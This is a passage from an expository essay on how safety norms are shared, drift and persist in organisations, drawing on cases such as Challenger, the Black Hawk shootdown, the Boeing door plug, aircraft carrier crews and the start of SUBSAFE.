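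Formal structure also produces different results in different settings. *Questioning Kaufman* (Fleischman, 2017) compared the Forest Service of the 1950s with the same agency today and with India's forest departments. The other cases had broadly similar structures but poorer outcomes. Fleischman attributed the difference to politics, including how far the public agreed on an agency's goals and how much corruption there was. If he is right, neither structure nor the rangers' common outlook was enough by itself. The rangers may have agreed easily because the groups supporting the Service also agreed. Kaufman replied that he had not ignored politics, and that the first part of his book dealt with the outside forces pulling rangers apart.

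### Organisations whose members disagree

Some researchers doubt that members of safe organisations agree as much as the argument requires. *Learning in a Constellation of Interconnected Practices: Canon or Dissonance?* (Gherardi and Nicolini, 2002) examines how engineers, site foremen and main contractors at a medium-sized building firm explained accidents. The three groups saw the causes differently. Discussion could bring their views into unstable agreement, but it produced as much tension and incoherence as order. Gherardi and Nicolini argue that people learn safety by comparing such perspectives, so a newcomer may learn from the groups' disagreements as well as from what they agree on.

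Paul Schulman found something similar at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993) describes departments that regularly disagreed about how the plant might behave and had to negotiate before they acted. Schulman called this variety of views "conceptual slack" and thought it protected the plant. If every department used the same model of the reactor, they would all miss whatever the model left out. When an engineer and an operator disagree, they may discover a danger that both would have missed if one had deferred to the other.

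The disagreements conflict less with the argument if they are about facts. Two departments can hold opposing theories about a pump and still agree that anyone with a doubt must raise it and that others must answer it. Schulman's account fits this reading, since the negotiation would not work if one department could ignore another's objections without anyone minding.

The building firm is harder to explain in this way. An explanation of an accident usually implies that someone should have acted differently. If a foreman blames a fall on the worker's carelessness and an engineer blames it on a badly planned scaffold, they disagree about responsibility as well as causes. Groups can evidently keep working together despite such differences, though the study examined their explanations and did not measure how safe the firm was. The argument is easier to defend if it requires agreement on only a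 few duties, such as reporting dangers and listening to warnings.

The duty to listen matters because speaking up may achieve nothing. Fisher and Chung cite Noort and colleagues' study of cockpit recordings from 172 aviation accidents. In all but two, crew members had voiced a safety concern, and the outcome depended on how others responded. The recordings come only from accidents, so they cannot be used to estimate how often warnings worked. But they do show that crew members can be willing to speak up even when the crew has no shared view of how others are obliged to respond.

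### Whose understanding it is

In *Taming Prometheus*, a review of research on safety culture, Silbey (2009) argues that talk of culture can hide differences of power and interest within an organisation. Managers and consultants often treat safety culture as a set of attitudes to measure and improve, and tend to look for the faulty attitudes among the lowest-ranking staff. Those staff then become responsible for dangers that may come from the design of the plant or the demands of its owners.

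The gas leak at Bhopal is one of her examples. After the leak, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. Government inspectors had earlier found that plant in good order, but after the accident they cited hundreds of longstanding violations. The appeal to Indian culture had drawn attention away from the company behind both plants.

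Silbey also connects the term's popularity with the weakening of regulation, unions and liability law in the United States since the 1980s. She found more than 2,250 articles that used it between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade. This timing is weaker evidence than the Bhopal case because many other things changed in the same years. Silbey does not claim that one trend caused the other.

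Her objection also applies to shared moral understanding. Attendings largely decided what counted as a normative error, and residents had to accept their view or risk their careers. A company could likewise announce that "we all share responsibility for safety" while cutting the staff who do the maintenance. When everyone in a workplace appears to agree, some may have learned that objecting is unwise.

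Researchers can partly guard against this by asking whether junior people can hold senior people to the same standard. The train drivers did this when they made controllers confirm an order that broke the rules. They had the support of a strong union and a signaller outside the company, which fits Silbey's suggestion that competing centres of power can make technology safer. Their example suggests that moral agreement among junior staff matters much more when they have some power of their own.

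### Just culture

An organisation might try to write down the line between an honest mistake and a breach of duty. Policies that do this are called "just culture" policies. The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He wanted staff to trust that they could report mistakes safely and to know which conduct their organisation would not tolerate. Punishing every error would discourage reports, but people who took care would think it unfair if nobody was ever punished.

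A widely used version, which David Marx developed for American hospitals in 2001, separates three kinds of conduct. Managers should console a nurse who makes a slip, such as misreading a label. They should coach one who has drifted into a risky habit without seeing the danger, and discipline one who knowingly takes a serious and unjustifiable risk. As in Bosk's hospital, they are not supposed to base their response on the amount of harm.

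Some evidence supports the hope that a just culture leads to more honest reports. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) recounts a study of drug errors in eight nursing units by Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School. Some units reported errors about ten times as often as others. Edmondson came to think that many of the units with high error reports were better led, and that their nurses reported more because they felt safe to do so. A hospital's recorded errors may therefore rise after it introduces a just-culture policy, and a manager could mistake the rise for a sign that the policy has failed.

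Applying the line takes judgement even when it is written down. Reason recommended a "substitution test" of whether another person with similar training and experience might have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual is probably unfair. The test is sensible, but its result depends on how the person's peers usually work. On the building site where nobody wore safety glasses when making only one cut, the test would excuse both the apprentice and everyone who taught her the shortcut.

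Sidney Dekker has objected that defining the categories matters less than deciding who applies them. A manager, a prosecutor and a fellow nurse may classify the same mistake differently under the same policy. One train driver told Fisher and Chung that drivers readily share mistakes with each other but are "not so keen" to share them with management. A written promise of fair treatment might change that, but drivers would first want to see how managers treated colleagues who had admitted mistakes.

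## Local practice: useful adaptation and drift into danger

On the plumbing apprentice's site, the rule required safety glasses, but workers usually went without them for a single cut. Safety researchers describe this as a gap between "work as imagined", which is the work set out in the written procedure, and "work as done". Almost every workplace has some gap, and it is often harmless or useful. Staff may depart from the written procedure to suit the conditions of their own site, which is known as local adaptation. But a workplace can also drift, as unsafe departures gradually spread and each one seems normal to the people who make it. Newcomers learn both the useful and the unsafe departures from the same colleagues.

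### Work as written and work as done

The gap exists even among careful people, partly because no procedure can foresee every situation. The people who write procedures also usually deal with one task at a time, while staff have to do several with whatever people and equipment are available that day, and their goals may conflict.

For *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (2022), Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues interviewed 12 of the 55 members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations of this kind. The squadron had to stay safe, build its skills, carry out its missions and obey the rules. For example, the official procedure for requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks. Crews had learned to submit a single page with all the necessary information, which the rules allowed.

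Some of the squadron's other routines conflicted with the rules. Crews passed their routines on informally, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had tested them for new risks or that the air force had adopted them as good practice. The researchers think crews kept routines to themselves because management treated rules as fixed limits. They studied one squadron, which they chose because it seemed good at finding such solutions, and they judged for themselves how much each routine helped.

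### Seamanship and paperwork

In *Paperwork at the Service of Safety?* (2009), Fabienne Knudsen reported that many Danish seafarers felt written procedures worked against their common sense, experience and professional knowledge, which they summed up as "seamanship". *Production and protection*, a paper on how seafarers handle pressure, draws on her work and describes good seamanship as keeping work safe through professional judgement, without waiting for instructions. A sailor who takes pride in this may see a checklist of things every competent sailor knows as a waste of time and an insult.

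At its best, seamanship is adaptation by people who know their ship better than whoever wrote its manual. But newcomers can learn the wrong lesson from pride in seamanship. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *New technology may weaken seafarers' professional judgment* (2020), opposing rules that seem irrelevant, or that someone wrote on land, can almost be part of a seafarer's identity. A young sailor who wants to belong may then dismiss a useful checklist along with a useless one. But *Procedure Negligence in Coastal Cargo* reports a survey in which 69 per cent disagreed with the statement that they never used written procedures in their work on board, though seafarers may be reluctant to admit ignoring them.

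Formal systems can also weaken practical knowledge by taking influence away from the people who have it. Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen, in *When safety science meets the practitioners*, examined this in Norwegian shipping and railways. International rules require ships to have a safety management system that outsiders can audit. Small boats with crews of four or fewer, carrying sand along the coast, came under the same regulations as oil tankers. Many companies hired consultants to write their systems. One ship's master said he and his consultant had started with about 43 pages, and he could no longer tell how many there were.

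Until 1993, the head of the traffic safety office at Norway's state railway reported directly to the managing director. That year the railway appointed a director of health, safety and environment above him, and he moved two levels down. Between 1995 and 1997, he warned senior managers in two meetings and two memos that the Røros line had no system to stop a train automatically if its driver passed a red signal, but they did not act. In January 2000, two trains collided on that line at Åsta, and 19 people died.

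Almklov and colleagues suggest that managers might have listened if he had kept his old position, but they cannot show this. The public inquiry into the collision instead blamed the railway for failing to adopt the systematic safety management that comparable industries had used for years. Both explanations may be right, since an experienced man had seen the danger and the organisation had no reliable way of acting on his warning.

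The railway staff who revised the traffic rules that year combined the two kinds of knowledge. The new system required them to derive the rules from a risk analysis. They tried this but did not trust it to make the trains safe enough, so they started from the existing rules and used risk analysis to check each change.

Almklov and colleagues found that practical knowledge lost status but remained in use. They did not judge whether the new systems made transport safer overall. Størkersen, one of those colleagues, later wrote in her doctoral thesis that in shipping, the routines that came with the new systems may well reduce crew injuries, but the paperwork distracts the people running the ship and can contribute to accidents.

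### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The best-known account of drift is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which draws on the thorough records that engineers kept. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets. After going through the records, Vaughan disagreed with the many people who had concluded that NASA managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the launch schedule.

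Engineers had designed the joint assuming that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded a ring. They calculated how deep the erosion could go and tested rings with worse damage. These still sealed, and each joint had a second ring as a backup, so the engineers formally classed the risk as acceptable and the shuttle flew again.

Engineers responded to later damage in the same way. Each time they found something unexpected, they acknowledged it as a possible danger, analysed it, and widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had got past the first ring. They accepted this too, partly because the second ring had held. Each safe flight seemed to confirm the previous decision, and the next analysis started from the damage they had already accepted.

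Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance", in which a group comes to treat as normal a result that would have alarmed it under its own earlier standard. On the eve of the last launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying because forecasters expected unusually cold weather. NASA managers questioned the engineers' evidence, which was incomplete and included damage on a warm day, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. In Vaughan's view, the managers were mostly following NASA's procedures, which required engineers to support a recommendation with firm data.

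One objection to her account is that the damage did not seem normal to everyone. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in a memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe. The memo suggests that acceptance was weakening among those who knew the joint best, and that rank and schedule pressure mattered at the end. Hindsight also makes the sequence look more ominous than it did at the time. Engineers accepted many other known defects in the shuttle in the same way, and most never caused an accident.

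The case for Vaughan's account became stronger in 2003, when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could harm the shuttle, but it had done so on most flights. Because shuttles damaged by foam had always come back, staff came to regard the damage as routine repair work between flights. NASA had changed its safety organisation after *Challenger*, and its staff knew about that accident well, yet they accepted a different defect in much the same way.

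### Practical drift over northern Iraq

Vaughan's engineers all worked on the same joint and discussed it in formal reviews. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, described a form of drift that spreads through several groups without any of them seeing the whole. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how American fighters came to shoot down the two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. He called the process "practical drift", and it has four stages:

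1. Planners write rules for a system whose parts must work closely together. In 1991 they laid down that fighters would check the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered, and that all aircraft inside it would use the same radio frequency.
2. The rules turn out to fit daily work badly. The army's helicopters flew low, often changed their plans at short notice and seldom had anything to do with the fighters.
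3. Each group adapts the rules to its own work. Helicopters began to enter the zone before the fighters and stayed on the frequency meant for aircraft outside it. Controllers on the radar aircraft that directed the traffic got used to this. Nothing went wrong for nearly three years, and new crews learned the habits as the normal way to operate.
4. The groups suddenly depend on each other again, and each assumes that the others are following the original rules. The fighter pilots did not expect to find friendly helicopters in the zone and could not hear them on the radio. They mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi aircraft, and the controllers did not stop them.

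A helicopter crew could have defended its choice of frequency because the choice made little difference on an ordinary day. It became dangerous in combination with what the fighters and controllers were doing. Someone judging a local practice therefore has to ask who else relies on the written rule, and the people who follow the practice may not know. Snook worked backwards from one disaster, so his study cannot show how often separate adaptations combine harmlessly.

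### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the left side of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. In September 2023, workers there had opened the plug and closed it again without the four bolts that stop it from sliding upwards.

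Workers had to open the plug to replace five faulty rivets beside it. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, was responsible for replacing the rivets, but only Boeing's door team had permission to open the plug. Boeing's written rules required anyone who disturbed a part that had already passed inspection to create a removal record, listing the steps for restoring the part and the inspections it would then need. On 17 September, someone wrote in the factory's tracking system that any removal "needs to [be] written first". Boeing later searched its systems for a removal record and found no sign that anyone had created one.

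The rule was hard to use. It was more than 50 pages long, linked to other instructions, and gave more exceptions than directions about when staff needed a record. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive said the company had responded to breaches by clarifying or adding to the text, which made it increasingly complex. From 2018 to 2023, the rule came up in 16 compliance cases with the Federal Aviation Administration.

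One man had most of the practical knowledge. He had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years and usually did any work that involved opening a plug. He said he made a removal record when he did so. He had shown one or perhaps two colleagues how to open and close a plug. He was on leave on 18 and 19 September, when the plug was open. The other four door-team members whom the NTSB interviewed had each worked on these doors for less than two years, and none had opened a plug. One of them, a team lead, said he had told his manager that the job needed special tools, which he did not have.

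Boeing had given its staff a course on removals, and all five interviewees had made removal records before. They learned the door work itself mainly by shadowing colleagues. The company had no list of tasks for trainees to master, no grading and no record of what anyone had learned, so a manager could not look up who knew how to open a plug. Trainees also had few chances to see a plug opened. From the start of 2022 until work began on this aircraft, the factory recorded plug openings or removals on only six aircraft, although it was building at least 30 a month.

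On the evening of 19 September, with no door team on duty, someone closed the plug. Staff were texting each other about refitting the cabin, and one of their photographs shows the plug shut with no bolts in the three visible positions. The next day an inspector signed off the related work after checking that the paperwork for the rivets was complete. She did not have to look at the aircraft to do this, and wall panels already covered the plug. A removal record would have required an inspection of the bolts, but there was no record, so nobody inspected them.

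The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It could not establish who opened or closed the door plug, or why there was no record. The omission may have been one person's mistake, but a habit is also plausible, because audits on Boeing's production lines had repeatedly found people removing parts without authorisation. The search of Boeing's files could find only documented openings, so the 62 plug openings or removals it found since 2018, each with a removal record, are weak evidence that staff normally followed the rule. The accident is therefore good evidence of how a rule and on-the-job training can fail together, but weaker evidence of drift.

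### How a group can notice a shared error

The NTSB warns that on-the-job training can pass "undesirable norms" from trainer to trainee, though it did not find that this had happened in the door team. People learn errors from tacit practice as readily as skills, as the apprentices' shortcuts showed. A newcomer is unlikely to recognise a mistake if its harm is rare or appears months later elsewhere. Once everyone in the group has learned the same mistake, nobody there will correct it, and the next newcomer will see everyone working the same way.

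To notice such a mistake, the group needs something to compare its practice with. A visitor may find the practice strange, or an accident may expose it, but visitors come only occasionally and accidents do harm. A written code is one of the few standards that stays the same while habits change. The manual's limit for the tank, for example, did not change as the pressure crept up unnoticed. Anyone who compared the rules for northern Iraq with the helicopters' actual flights could likewise have seen the difference.

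Someone still has to compare practice with the written code and take any difference seriously. At Renton, the person who opened the plug was also the person most likely to have to report it, so when no report was made, the rule alerted nobody. Boeing has since designed cords that would leave removed bolts hanging in view, so that a failure to put them back would be visible without any paperwork. A code also stops working as a warning if it fits the work so badly that staff depart from it every day, because a dangerous departure then looks like all the others. Codes can also change along with practice. NASA's engineers compared the damaged rings with a written standard every time, and then revised what they would accept.

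### Telling adaptation from drift

Good intentions are a poor guide to whether a departure from the rules is safe. The helicopter crews, the shuttle engineers and the Norwegian rule-writers were all trying to do their jobs well. In *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a review based on 254 publications, Gill separates constructive from destructive reasons for breaking rules, and personal choice from the influence of others. He adds that observers often disagree about which reasons are constructive.

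Four questions about the departure itself are more useful. Do the managers responsible for the rule know about the departure? Can the people departing from the rule explain why it does not fit and why their own way is safe? Do they report what they do, so that others can see how often it happens and how it turns out? Can they reverse it before anyone is hurt? Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues asked similar questions about the Dutch squadron's routines, including whether managers knew of them and whether anyone had tested them for risks. The four questions are a rule of thumb, and nobody has shown that they predict accidents.

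| Departure | Known to management? | Reasoned? | Reported? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch crews request land on a single page | Yes, the authorities receive the page | Yes, the full paperwork takes at least two weeks | Yes, each request is in writing | Yes, crews can return to the full paperwork |
| Helicopters stay on the outside frequency | In part; controllers knew but the fighter pilots did not | Only from the helicopters' point of view | No | Not once the fighters had fired |
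| Someone opens the door plug without a record | Unknown | Unknown | No | Yes, until the aircraft flew |
| NASA flies with eroded O-rings | Yes | Yes, with calculations and tests | Yes, in formal reviews | Between flights, but not after ignition |

The single-page request is clearly adaptation, and the helicopters' use of the radio is clearly drift. The door plug case fails the question about reporting, which is enough to call the departure unsafe, but too little is known to say whether it was part of a wider habit. The apprentice's single cut also does badly on these questions. Her colleagues knew about it and had some reason for it, but nobody would have reported it, and an eye injury can be permanent.

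The O-ring case is hard to judge by the four questions. NASA's managers knew about the damage, and the engineers explained and recorded each decision to accept it. The agency could stop flying at any time, but nobody could shut down a booster after ignition. Although the decisions ended in seven deaths, they look better than the Dutch crews' less official routines on three of the four questions.

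One response is to make the question about reasons stricter by requiring people to say in advance what result would prove them wrong. If the engineers had agreed in 1981 to stop flights as soon as gas got past the first O-ring in a joint, they would have had to stop well before January 1986. But they might instead have chosen a limit that the damage did not reach until the day of the accident. To set a good limit, they needed to know how the joint behaved in the cold, which they did not yet understand in 1981.

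## How norms survive turnover and growth

The helicopter crews' unsafe radio habits over northern Iraq outlasted the people who began them, but turnover can erode safe practices. A growing organisation must also teach many newcomers at once. Whether a norm lasts depends on how much of it each newcomer picks up and how many people are left to learn from.

Researchers have studied how norms survive turnover by introducing an odd practice into a laboratory group, replacing the members one at a time, and recording how long the practice lasted.

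### Planted norms in the laboratory

In 1961 the psychologists R. C. Jacobs and Donald Campbell ran an experiment using the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. Participants called out how far they thought it had moved. Because the light doesn't really move, people rely heavily on each other's estimates, and ordinary participants settled at about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell put one to three collaborators, posing as participants, into groups of two to four and had them say that the light had moved 15 or 16 inches. After each round of estimates, a newcomer replaced one member of the group, until all the collaborators had gone.

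MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, report that estimates fell sharply towards the natural figure in every version of this experiment. The number of plants made little clear difference, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought that three in a group of four might create a lasting tradition. Some exaggeration still lasted for several generations after the last plant had left. Jacobs and Campbell explained the decline by saying that each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people he had listened to, and then became the example for the next.

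MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too strange to last. It was almost four times the natural estimate, and it allowed only an inch of variation, whereas people's estimates usually spread over about seven. They ran a new version with groups of four teenage boys who did not know each other. Each boy called out 30 estimates per generation. The plants' estimates covered a 7-inch range, centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. One plant left after each of the first three generations, and the groups then continued without plants for eight more. In groups that never had plants, the median estimate stayed between 4 and 6 inches.

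| Generation after the last plant left | Estimates within the planted range, 12-inch norm | Estimates within the planted range, 18-inch norm | Median estimate, 12-inch norm | Median estimate, 18-inch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 63% | 11.2 in | 16.5 in |
| 2 | 83% | 28% | 10.5 in | 12.5 in |
| 4 | 72% | 5% | 9.5 in | 7.7 in |
| 6 | 37% | 1% | 8.2 in | 6.5 in |
| 8 | 27% | 2% | 7.5 in | 6.0 in |

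By the fourth of these generations, nobody left in the room had ever heard a planted participant give an estimate. Most estimates in the 12-inch groups still fell within the planted range, while the 18-inch norm had almost disappeared. The exaggeration, measured from a natural estimate of 4.5 inches, shrank by roughly a tenth per generation in the 12-inch groups and by a quarter in the 18-inch groups. Seven losses of a tenth, each too small to notice at a single handover, would remove about half of a norm.

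The exact rates mean little, because MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups of each kind. But the 12-inch and 18-inch groups differed only in how far the planted norm lay from the natural one, so that difference is a convincing explanation for the gap between them. The evidence that a wider range also helps a norm last is weaker, because it depends on a comparison with Jacobs and Campbell's groups, who also sat 8 feet from the light instead of 16.

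Karl Weick, who later joined the Berkeley project, and D. P. Gilfillan tested a more practical norm in 1971. In their game, three people who could not communicate each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters gave each group either an easy procedure or a complicated one, then replaced one member at a time over 11 generations. Groups given a complicated procedure had changed to an easier one by the fourth generation, while groups given an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

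Weick and Gilfillan told every newcomer the group's procedure, so nobody had to work it out by watching, but the complicated procedures still disappeared. Restating a rule to each new arrival may fail to preserve it if the group has found an easier way to get the same result. This is a bad sign for safety rules that take extra effort, such as fetching safety glasses for one cut. However, the easier procedure in the game worked just as well, while a shortcut on a building site can seem to work just as well until someone is hurt.

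### Norms that belong to a role

In *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, the sociologist Lynne Zucker (1977) used the moving-light experiment to test whether a norm lasts longer when it seems to come from an organisation. She compared three settings. In the first, newcomers only heard another participant's estimates. In the second, the experimenter described the participants as members of an organisation, and in the third the experienced member also held a named office in it. The more "institutionalised" the setting, the more uniformly people passed the estimate on, the better they maintained it and the more they resisted attempts to change it.

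Zucker's *Institutional Theories of Organization* (1987) later connected this with formal roles and routines, which do not depend on any one person. A chemical plant might tell its new operators that Maria checks a certain valve every night, or that the shift safety officer does. If Zucker is right, the check is more likely to survive Maria's departure in the second case. She also warned that such stability does harm when people stop noticing better ways to do the job.

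Zucker also argued that penalties can weaken a practice, because threatening people implies that they have an attractive alternative. The intensive-care programme in Michigan seems to count against this, since its leaders kept firm sanctions in reserve and infections still fell. Perhaps penalties help at first and do harm only once people take the practice for granted, but that is a guess.

The participants in these experiments had little reason to care about the answer. MacNeil and Sherif point out that attitudes people care about, such as religious and political ones, can last for generations even after they no longer suit the circumstances. An operator who has seen a colleague burned may hold on to a safety norm in the same way. Her successors, who have only heard about the accident, are more like the newcomers in the experiments.

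A computer simulation suggests that newcomers also need enough experienced people to learn from. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), six artificial agents inferred norms from each other's behaviour as new agents replaced old ones. The researchers expected norms to drift when agents' lifespans were too short. Obligations tied to a particular role were especially hard to pass on, because a new agent in that role had only one predecessor to learn from. Boeing's door team had a similar weakness, since one man usually did any work that involved opening a door plug. The researchers programmed every agent to comply with the norms it learned, so the simulation leaves out people who understand a norm but ignore it.

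### How a carrier replaces its crew

US Navy aircraft carriers are an extreme case of turnover in a dangerous workplace. Rochlin and colleagues found that almost the entire crew changes about every forty months and half the officers leave each year. A senior officer told them that the ship was manned with 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aircraft up close. The researchers followed two carriers, *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise*, under four captains, through their training and across the Pacific.

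Newcomers learn some of what they need from manuals. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy's written guidelines "the book of historical errors" because they rule out actions that have ended badly before. The manuals also describe individual tasks in detail, but none explains how to make the whole ship work smoothly, and probably nobody in the Navy knows every task involved. One senior chief said of the written procedures, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it." After the Second World War, crews had to learn to handle jets and angled flight decks while at sea, and they wrote down little of what they learned.

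Crews cannot simply copy another ship's methods, because no two carriers are quite alike. The first crew of one new carrier could not position aircraft effectively on the deck, partly because their planning model stood at right angles to the real deck. This made it hard to picture where the aircraft would go.

Rochlin and colleagues identified three ways in which a ship keeps its working knowledge:

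- Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, often have long service in one kind of work and move between similar ships. The researchers thought that they were in some ways the most important.
- Many officers and some of the crew have served on other carriers, though in different jobs.
- People join and leave continually, even during a deployment, so newcomers nearly always find experienced shipmates on board. Only a major refit breaks this continuity.

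A sailor who leaves one carrier may take what he knows to another, and his replacement may come from a third, so much of the experience that leaves a ship stays in the Navy. A chief who has worked on several ships can notice that one crew has become careless, although he could also bring a bad habit with him. The laboratory groups had no such supply of experienced newcomers, so no outsider could restore a norm once it had slipped.

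Everyone on board except the most junior both teaches and learns. A lieutenant commander typically tries to master his present job while training his juniors and learning about his next post. Officers have authority over the chiefs but must learn the details of the work from them. Sailors also spread lessons from ship to ship through "sea stories".

Even the newest sailors have to share the duty to halt flight operations, because events on deck can happen too quickly for anyone to consult a superior. The Navy also protects newcomers from their own mistakes. As many as a dozen people may listen on the radio while crews set the arresting gear for a landing. Experienced listeners react almost at once to any departure from routine, although the conversation at first sounds like chatter to an outsider.

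Rochlin and colleagues credited high turnover with some of the aircraft carriers' reliability. Young officers arrive with new ideas, and old chiefs have to defend the traditional methods against them, which helps to prevent complacency. But turnover also slows improvement. An officer who is particularly good at a task may never do it at sea again, and crews often lose an individual's innovation before it has taken hold.

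The researchers also saw a crew that had less time to learn, because the Navy had cut its carrier's preparation for deployment by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish their training during a difficult exercise at sea. They got through it, partly because the referees adapted the evaluation, but the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. Officers and crew were unhappy with their own performance, and morale suffered. Rochlin and colleagues also suggested that an overloaded exercise may have contributed to the *Enterprise*'s grounding on a rock off San Diego.

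This evidence comes from one ship on one exercise, and the observers, who already believed in the value of training, judged the danger by eye. They were also writing for a Navy journal at a time of tight budgets, and they argued for keeping experienced chiefs and time at sea. They had no carrier without such chiefs for comparison, so they could not tell how much each source of continuity contributed. The new carrier offers a partial comparison, because its crew had the Navy's ranks, manuals and schools but still had a great deal to learn before beginning serious air operations.

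### The arithmetic of growth

An aircraft carrier replaces its crew without getting bigger. A growing firm has to hire additional staff as well as replace those who leave, so its share of experienced people can fall much faster.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, has doubled in size every year, and loses 10 per cent of its people a year. A year ago it had 500 staff, of whom 450 remain, so 45 per cent of the present staff have been there for more than a year. Two years ago it had 250, of whom about 203 remain, so 20 per cent have been there for more than two years.

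The same reasoning gives a general formula. If headcount grows at a continuous rate *g*, then *T* years ago it was exp(−*gT*) of its present size. If people leave at a continuous rate *q*, a fraction exp(−*qT*) of those earlier staff are still there. Multiplying the two fractions gives:

share of staff with more than *T* years' tenure = exp(−(*g* + *q*)*T*)

For the doubling firm, *g* is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, and *q* is about 0.11. Growth therefore matters much more than departures. Even if nobody left, the share of staff who have been there for more than a year would rise only from 45 to 50 per cent.

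The formula does not fit a ship where everyone serves for exactly forty months. If the tours are evenly staggered, 28 of every 40 sailors, or 70 per cent, arrived more than twelve months ago.

| Organisation | Past one year | Past two years | Past forty months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm of constant size, 10% leave each year | 90% | 81% | 70% |
| Firm growing by half each year, 10% leave | 60% | 36% | 18% |
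| Firm doubling each year, 10% leave | 45% | 20% | 7% |
| Firm doubling each year, nobody leaves | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Ship of constant size, staggered forty-month tours | 70% | 40% | 0% |

In the doubling firm, first-year employees outnumber everyone else, while on the ship each first-year sailor has more than two longer-serving shipmates to learn from.

The formula holds only if growth and departures have been steady for at least *T* years and everyone is equally likely to leave. It underestimates how many experienced staff the firm keeps if most leavers are recent recruits, and overestimates it if early employees leave to start their own companies. A single burst of hiring affects tenure more briefly than steady growth does. If the firm stopped growing after its last doubling, 90 per cent of its staff would have more than a year's tenure twelve months later, but many of them would have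 learned the job when there were few people to teach them.

### Tenure and norms

Norms can survive even when many members are new. If half of a carrier's officers leave each year, only about half can have been on board for more than a year, roughly the same share as in a firm that doubles in size each year. Yet Rochlin and colleagues regarded the carriers as remarkably reliable. It helps that the officers come from the same Navy and work with chiefs who know the job. A firm that recruits from many unrelated employers has no such common background, unless most of its recruits share a profession, as the Forest Service's foresters did.

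Long tenure does not guarantee that someone follows a norm either. Someone who has worked at a plant for ten years may have skipped a check for nine of them, and a recruit from a stricter plant may be more careful on the first day. A company-wide average can also hide large differences between teams. If the doubling firm spreads its recruits evenly, a team of 20 will have nine people past their first year. If it groups recruits in new teams, some teams will have nobody experienced to learn from, though the average is the same.

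MacNeil and Sherif describe a norm that collapsed during rapid growth. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Old soldiers at first had some success teaching this to new conscripts, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still spoke that way. The large number of newcomers was probably one cause. MacNeil and Sherif also point out that American society had no general custom of this kind, and that enlisted men now had a better chance of becoming officers. The army did not need the custom to fight, so its loss is poor evidence of how quickly a useful safety norm would disappear.

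English spelling, another of their examples, has lasted for centuries, although it is full of awkward conventions introduced by Norman-French scribes. Every child has to learn it from the beginning. Dictionaries probably help keep it fixed. But any literate reader can also see a spelling mistake, whereas a skipped safety check usually leaves nothing for others to see.

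## Written codes backed by inspection and training: submarines and nuclear power

Since 1963 the US Navy has used its Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE) to catch skipped safety checks on the parts of its submarines that keep water out. A check counts only if someone has signed a record of it. The Navy backs this written code with audits and yearly training. American nuclear power companies set up a similar combination after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Both systems have outlasted their founders but have had serious lapses.

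### The loss of USS *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who was then in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, told Congress that nobody knew the exact cause, but he gave the Navy's best reconstruction (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

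At least one pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. Spray then short-circuited electrical parts, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. As a last resort, the crew used compressed air to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, but this worked too slowly, probably because moisture in the air pipes had frozen.

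The shipyard had already found substandard joints in *Thresher*. She had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the yard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 may have been.

### What SUBSAFE requires

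The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months and issued its certification rules that December. It changed the rules 37 times in the next 11 years, then collected them in a manual in 1974.

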